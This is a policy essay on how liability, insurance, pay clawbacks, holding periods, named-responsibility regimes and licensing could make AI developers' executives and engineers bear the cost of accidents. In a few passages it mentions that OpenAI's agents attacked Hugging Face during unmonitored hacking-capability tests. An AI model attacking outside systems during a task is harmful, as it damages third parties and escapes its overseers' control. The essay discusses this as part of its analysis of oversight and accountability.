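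Besides setting prices, insurers can fund safety research and set safety standards. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and helps develop safer designs. Trout thinks insurers could likewise pay for AI safety research that no single developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit from the results. He does not expect fair premiums alone to slow a race between developers, because each would still face the same trade-off between taking care and being first. To change that, insurers would have to set minimum safety standards and refuse to cover developers that did not meet them.

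Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain if policymakers accepted his argument. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it is one of several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk and offer special cover for it. Trout says the company did not fund his research. He also does not claim that the present market will achieve the benefits he describes, and thinks governments would have to intervene to get most of them.

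### Why premiums may take little notice of safety

Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, expect insurers to leave r close to zero. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they predict that premiums will depend mainly on a developer's size and industry. Such premiums may keep insurers solvent, but a developer that doubled its safety budget would pay about the same as before.

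They base this on insurance against cyberattacks. In 2012, the American government convened experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would discover which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by revenue and industry. They ask customers long lists of security questions and rarely examine their computers, so a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly.

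Insurers also lacked good records of past attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and premiums rose sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff add that an insurer may avoid collecting detailed incident reports in case the victims' lawyers obtain them, a reason its customers can share.

They expect the same problems with AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and had difficulty meeting five more.

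Some evidence supports the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (requiring users to prove their identity in more than one way) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes demand it, but point out that a customer may forget to switch it on for some old accounts.

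Insurers may therefore be able to spread simple safeguards even if they can't judge how well a company applies them. For example, an insurer could ask whether a developer runs its monitoring software during every test of a model's hacking ability. OpenAI had not been doing so before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the question would have been useful. An insurer would find it much harder to judge whether the people reading the alerts understood them.

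Frontier developers are also few, so an insurer selling one of them billions of dollars of cover could afford to inspect it more closely than an ordinary business. Nobody has yet shown that such an inspection can predict accidents. Until someone does, Schwarcz and Wolff's forecast seems more likely for the policies developers can buy, and those policies will weaken the incentive for losses up to their coverage limits.

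### Doctors who respond without paying

The formula counts only money that people lose through their shares. Medicine offers a test of whether liability can influence people who will not pay for it. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, noted that American doctors typically carry almost complete insurance, although theory predicts that insurers would leave them to pay part of the cost of claims. She argued that this is partly because an insurer that pays the whole cost has more reason to defend the doctor well in court.

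Doctors with full cover and flat premiums would ignore the threat of lawsuits if only their own money mattered to them. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied what happens without that threat. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their families can sue over their own treatment there, and everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, some active-duty patients also moved to civilian care, where they could sue.

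Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. According to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, NBER's 2018 summary of an earlier version of the study, the records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing.

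A family that sues over treatment in a military hospital has to sue the government, because federal law protects the doctors from paying damages. In one study, the possibility of a lawsuit still seemed to change how those doctors treated their patients. They may worry about an investigation, their professional record or having to defend their decisions, but the study does not establish which.

This suggests that liability may influence engineers who own few shares, and that insurance may leave part of the incentive in place even when it pays the whole bill. But a patient's records usually identify the doctor who ordered or omitted a test, whereas responsibility for an AI system often lies with several teams. The doctors in the study were also salaried and their patients were healthier than average, so the effect might differ elsewhere.

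The extra tests did not measurably improve patients' health, so the doctors may have been protecting themselves more than their patients. Engineers who feared a lawsuit might similarly favour tests that would look good in court.

### Where insurance would weaken safety most

Insurance matters most where the other links are strong. A small developer is a likely example, because its founder may own much of the company, be unable to sell her shares, and decide for herself which tests to run.

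Suppose the person deciding whether to run safety tests owns 20% of a developer worth $500 million, and $100,000 of tests would cut the chance of a $30 million claim by one percentage point. Without insurance, the tests save the company $300,000 on average. Her share is $60,000 of the saving and $20,000 of the cost, so she runs them. If a policy covered the whole claim at a flat premium, she would gain nothing from the tests and would skip them. With a $12 million deductible, her share of the average saving would be $24,000, slightly more than her share of the cost, but a young company might not want to risk having to pay $12 million.

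If the same founder's company caused a $5 billion accident, it could lose only the $500 million it is worth, so it has little reason to insure against the rest. Shavell gives the example of someone with $20,000 who faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. Full cover would cost him $10,000, and 80% of that would pay for damages he could not have paid himself.

Small developers are therefore likely to insure mainly against routine claims. Trout says large customers practically require developers to carry general liability and cyber policies. This insurance may cover the whole loss from a routine claim, and a flat premium would then leave the developer with no legal cost to avoid.

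One advantage of routine claims is that insurers see enough of them to learn which developers cause the most harm and charge those developers more. Suppose that after paying a $200 million claim, an insurer raised the developer's premium by $20 million a year for five years. The developer would eventually bear half of the loss, so it would have half as much incentive to prevent the next one as it would without insurance. It could avoid some of the increase by switching to an insurer that cared more about winning customers than about past claims.

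Customers also punish some routine failures, but mainly those that affect them. If a small developer with full cover and a flat premium exposed the private data of people who aren't its customers, it might not lose any money or customers.

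## What could make the costs reach the people who decide?

Removing Anthropic's insurance would raise Dario Amodei's gain from preventing a $10 billion accident by only about 3%. Longer holding periods for shares, penalties on executives' pay and clearer responsibility could each have a larger effect, because they address bigger reasons that liability costs don't reach the people who decide.

### Making executives keep their shares

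A longer holding period stops an executive from selling shares before the damage is known. If Amodei had to keep all his shares until any accident had become known, his horizon weight would rise from one half to one, and his gain from the extra tests would double to $1.3 million. He would then want the same tests as the company. The company would still refuse the extra tests if the delay cost $7.5 billion.

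Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano proposed a rule of this kind in *Reforming Executive Compensation* (2009). Executives would receive shares and options that they could not cash in until two to four years after leaving. Without that wait, an executive who feared an accident could resign and sell.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that American companies cut the growth of research and other investment around the time when more of the chief executive's shares were due to vest. The companies had usually set those dates years earlier, so they had not chosen them to suit their current prospects. The study did not measure safety, but safety research also costs money now and brings its benefits later, so companies may cut back on it for the same reason.

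Executives dislike having most of their wealth in one company and will want more pay if they can't sell their shares. Spamann notes that they may also turn down risky but profitable projects, which hurts shareholders but may benefit people outside the company who would have borne the risk. British regulators relaxed a similar restriction in 2025, cutting the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four, partly to help London compete for staff.

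### Taking back pay

A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already awarded. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover bonuses from the previous three years that were based on incorrect accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong. The company cannot repay executives or insure them against the loss, so they bear the cost themselves.

The rule has little to do with accidents, because it applies only when a company has to correct its accounts. It also covers only pay tied to financial results or the share price. Most of the target pay of Anthropic's executives is in awards that vest with time, which the rule doesn't cover. A board can write a broader policy. Microsoft can recover pay after misconduct as well as after an accounting correction, and Boeing's policy extends to executives whose violations, or careless supervision of people who commit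 them, compromise the safety of its products.

Most of the evidence comes from voluntary clawbacks for false accounts. Among industrial companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, the number with such a policy grew from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. Earlier research had found fewer misstatements after companies adopted these policies. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked whether managers had simply switched to other ways of managing earnings, in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation*.

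One study matched 236 companies that adopted a clawback with 236 similar ones that did not, and compared how each group changed. Managers with clawbacks relied less on accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, to raise profits, and more on changes to the business itself, such as cutting research. An auditor may reject a dishonest estimate but will rarely object to a smaller research budget. Total manipulation did not fall. The companies that made these cuts looked more profitable at first, but the gain disappeared within three years.

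The shift was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose investors traded in and out quickly. A frontier developer with listed shares could easily be both, and the research its managers cut to reach a target might be safety research. Chan and colleagues also mention another possible explanation for the drop in misstatements, that managers avoid announcing corrections that would cost them their bonuses. A safety clawback that applied only after a company had declared a serious incident would give executives a similar reason to call it minor, so someone outside the company would have to decide which incidents are serious.

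A clawback is also a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. The executive in the dairy case received $200,000 for launching on time, and launching without the tests left a 2% chance of an accident. If the company could take the bonus back after an accident, the bonus would still be worth $196,000 to her on average. For the threat to outweigh the bonus, the company would have to take far more than the bonus itself, such as several years of shares.

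Boards may be reluctant to demand money from a chief executive they want to keep. Arlen and Kraakman explain that punishing employees after the harm is done is also bad for the company, so employees may doubt that it will follow through. Liability makes the threat more credible, they explain, by giving the company a reason to carry it out. The US Justice Department tried to strengthen this reason in a three-year pilot, begun in March 2023, that reduced a company's criminal fine by whatever the company recovered or withheld from those responsible. The chemical company Albemarle withheld $763,453 in bonuses and received a matching reduction. It thereby passed on about a third of one percent of its bribery settlement of more than $218 million.

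### Microsoft's security bonus

A bonus for safety works before any accident and without a court. Microsoft introduced one for cybersecurity after Chinese hackers read American officials' email in 2023 and a government review board called the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024, Microsoft promised in *Prioritizing security above all else* to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress toward security goals. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also began to consider security when setting ordinary employees' pay.

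Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to cut his cash bonus for that year to reflect what its pay committee called his "personal accountability", according to GeekWire. The board cut it by about $5.5 million, to $5.2 million. Cybersecurity Dive puts his total pay at more than $79 million, about $71.2 million of it in shares. That was 63% more than the $48.5 million he received the year before. Without the cut, he would have received about 7% more.

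The permanent scheme ties less pay to security. In the 2025 fiscal year, Nadella's target pay was about $60 million, made up of $50 million in shares, $2.5 million in salary and a cash bonus of about $7.5 million. Microsoft based 70% of the bonus on revenue and profit and 30% on the board's view of his work in three areas, including security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that security would count for a third of that 30%. For Nadella, that comes to about $750,000, or 1.25% of his target pay. The number of shares he receives depends mainly on revenue growth, adjusted for how Microsoft's share price performs against those of other companies.

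The board gave Nadella a combined score of 152% of target for the three areas that year. In July 2025, just after the year ended, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier update had not fully fixed. His pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million in the next fiscal year, but Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* (2026) attributes the fall to weak revenue at Xbox, the games business. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* (2026) reports a cash bonus of $10.3 million.

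The scheme may still have worked. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security, and the new pay rules may have helped managers take that work seriously. But a government report had also just harshly criticized the company, which sells a lot of software to governments, so it would probably have spent heavily on security anyway.

Larger bonuses at an AI developer would make staff more likely to focus on whatever the bonuses measure. A board could reduce this risk by judging the work as a whole, as Microsoft's board does, but directors who admire their chief executive may give him generous scores.

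### Naming the person responsible

Britain's Senior Managers Regime tries to solve a different problem, the difficulty of tying a company's failure to a particular person. It began with banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager. Each manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who runs what, so no important area lacks an owner. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, provided it shows she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this in 2016. Banks may not pay a manager's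 fine, and nobody may insure her against it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behavior. But the firms were answering their own regulator about rules it enforced, and a survey cannot show how individuals would have behaved under the old rules. Banks had also changed in other ways since the crisis.

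Regulators have penalised few people under the regime. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, more closely resembles an AI launch. In April 2018, TSB moved its five million customers to a new computer system, which broke down immediately. The PRA found that Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them properly, and fined him £81,620 in 2023. TSB had paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

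The fine was small and came five years after the failure. But the regulator only had to show what Abarca was responsible for and what a reasonable person in his job would have checked. It did not have to prove that he was dishonest or that he alone had caused the failure. Under that standard, the executive in the dairy case would have struggled to defend refusing an engineer's written request for more tests.

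### What would an AI version name?

A useful version for AI developers would cover the decisions that their policies don't clearly assign to anyone. One person would answer for each launch, another for the isolation and monitoring of test environments, and another for the money and computing power that safety teams receive. If someone had been responsible for OpenAI's hacking tests before the attack on Hugging Face, that person would have had to decide whether to monitor the tests and whether to continue them after the June 27 alarm, and would have had a reason to ask what other teams had seen.

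In the earlier example, dividing the tests among ten managers left each with a hundredth of the incentive to run them. Putting one person in charge of all the tests would restore the full $50,000 incentive, but that is still less than the $200,000 launch bonus. Naming a head of safety who can't postpone a launch would give the company someone to blame, but the same people would still decide when to launch.

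Parts of such a regime have appeared in bills. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance. An early version also required an executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but its sponsor removed this after the industry objected. In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond has proposed a law that would require every business that develops or uses AI to appoint an AI officer. Neither bill combined the three things that give the banking regime its force: approval by a regulator, a written list of duties for each senior person, and fines on those who neglect them.

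Britain already imposes a narrower form of personal responsibility on senior managers at technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a senior manager can be prosecuted if the company withholds information from the regulator and she did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Courts find it easier to judge whether a company concealed information than whether it tested enough.

### Bankers who married too late

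The best evidence that people run a company differently when their own wealth is at stake comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880.

When a woman married under the old law, her husband gained control of much of her property, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected wives' property, but only in later marriages. Suppose two bankers each have $10,000 and a wife with $10,000. If both end up with large debts, the one who married before the law could lose $20,000, while the one who married after it could lose $10,000. Many bankers risked such debts because they owned shares in their banks, and shareholders could owe more than they had invested.

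Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

The comparison is persuasive because bankers presumably did not time their weddings to suit their lending. States also changed their laws in different years, so men who married in the same year could face different rules. This helps separate the effect of the laws from the fact that men who married later were often younger and less experienced. The managers' caution also resembles safety effort, because it protected other people from a rare disaster.

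But a New England bank was small, and its president could see most of the loans himself. His household's property was also large compared with what he might owe. An AI founder with $20 billion could lose half of it and live as before, and everything an engineer owns would cover almost none of the harm.

Making executives liable for the full loss could also backfire. Spamann warns that even careful people might refuse to serve, or demand a very large pay premium, if a mistaken verdict could ruin them. He suggests that companies could instead use their charters and contracts to make managers owe a fixed percentage of the damage from bad decisions. He thinks this is more promising for unlisted companies, which have no market price to guide managers' pay. OpenAI is unlisted, and its chief executive owns no shares in it.

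In the dairy case, the developer lost $500 million. If the executive knew that a court would make her pay 4% of that, or $20 million, the tests would save her $200,000 on average, about as much as the launch bonus. By contrast, Virginia law caps what managers of the state's companies owe shareholders at $100,000 or a year's cash pay, whichever is greater, except for wilful misconduct. If that cap applied to Amodei and his salary were his only cash pay, he could owe at most about $654,000. Cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point would then save him about $6,500 on average.

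### Licences and malpractice

A licence would put an engineer's career at risk at every company, not just the one where she caused harm, so she could not avoid the cost by moving to a rival that replaces her shares. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. Like doctors, they would agree on technical standards and discipline members who broke them. Sharma also wants to give engineers more control over design. An engineer who could lose her licence for approving an untested system would have a strong reason to refuse, and her manager could not easily replace her with someone willing to approve it.

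Bryan Choi considers a malpractice standard for AI in *AI Malpractice* (2024). In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the professional met the customary standards of her field, rather than what a reasonable person would have done, and it accepts a range of competent opinion. Choi thinks this suits essential services whose experts disagree about the right method. He doubts that AI is essential yet and favours strict liability for now. A malpractice standard may become appropriate later, he thinks, for questions on which experts still disagree. Under strict liability the developer would pay more often, but liability would still reach the engineer only indirectly.

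A standard based on custom can also protect careless people if the custom is lax. If every developer gives its testers a week, an engineer who does the same has met the standard of her profession, even if a week is too short.

Licensing has not become common in ordinary software. In 1999, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, opposed it as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013 and abandoned it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so requiring licences for a frontier developer's staff would take a new law.

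A law requiring engineers to be licensed would need an examination, and experts don't yet agree on how to make a frontier model safe. The examination could still test whether engineers know how to isolate a test environment or document an alarm, which would have been relevant at OpenAI. Licensing would also reduce the supply of engineers and raise their pay, and it would mainly affect people who don't choose the launch date.

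### Do the new AI laws reach individuals?

The main laws on frontier AI penalise companies. The Illinois law in the table covers only the use of AI in therapy, but it allows fines against individuals.

| Law | Largest fine | Who pays | Protection for staff who report danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The developer | Its own rules for staff who work on the most serious risks |
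| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The developer | General state labour law |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | $10,000 per violation | An individual or a company | General state whistleblower law |
| European Union, AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for general-purpose models | The developer | The EU's whistleblower directive |

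A $1 million fine on a developer worth $1.5 trillion is too small to noticeably change the value of any executive's shares, though the European fine could be far larger. The EU treats individuals more strictly in cybersecurity than in AI. Under its NIS2 directive, directors of important businesses such as power companies must approve and oversee security measures and can be liable for failures. In serious cases, authorities can seek to temporarily suspend a chief executive from managing the company.

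California's law may still affect individuals indirectly. A large developer must let staff covered by the law report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and brief its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The briefings make it harder for a director to claim she never heard of a problem, a claim shareholders must disprove when they sue over a failure of oversight.

An employee who sues over retaliation in California can recover her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the EU, courts presume that punishment after a protected report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

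Whistleblowers mainly help at an earlier step, by raising the chance that the company has to pay at all. DuPont's incinerator was worth buying if the chance of a penalty exceeded 19%. If the company had thought the chance was 10%, and legal protection for its toxicologists had raised that to 25%, the incinerator would have become the cheaper choice with no change in the damages.

Rewarding whistleblowers may matter more than protecting them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, American law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. None of the laws in the table offers them a share of the fine. But rewards would attract weak claims, and an engineer might delay reporting a danger until the report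 would earn a larger reward.

### Could personal penalties make safety worse?

Economic theory predicts that a company may avoid finding evidence that could be used against it. Personal penalties give each employee a similar reason to keep quiet, even when the company would gain by reporting. An engineer who left a test environment open to the internet might close it and tell nobody.

Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who promptly report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a suspension or fine, provided the mistake was unintentional and did not cause an accident. As a partial solution, an AI regulator could offer engineers the same protection for near misses while still penalising those who hide them. However, some careless people would escape punishment by reporting themselves.

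Scapegoating is a stronger objection to penalties on engineers than to penalties on executives. Founders' companies already seem to shift blame onto finance chiefs, and after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A list of duties drawn up in advance makes scapegoating harder, as long as it starts with top executives and a regulator checks that the people on it have the power to carry out their duties.

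Frakes and Gruber show that fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to order tests of little value to anyone. Similarly, an executive who faces ruin if a launch goes wrong, and gets only a bonus if it goes well, could hold back a model that would help many people. The New England evidence is mildly reassuring. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that limiting bankers' liability increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the extra risk the bankers took did not seem to produce much growth. AI developers may currently err so far toward speed that some added caution would be welcome, but that depends on how dangerous their models are.

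Personal liability could also drive people away from the companies that most need them. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) studied an Indian reform that made outside directors easier to punish for corporate misconduct. More outside directors left, especially at companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits and regulation. The most careful candidates might similarly refuse to oversee safety at a reckless AI developer, leaving the job to someone who worried less about the consequences.

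Researchers can leave more easily than directors because every rival wants to hire them. If one developer made its staff hold their shares for ten years, a competitor could offer the same pay without that condition. A rule covering every developer that sells in a large market would prevent those companies from competing this way. An engineer could still move to a developer that sold only outside that market, but she would have to give up a lot to do so.
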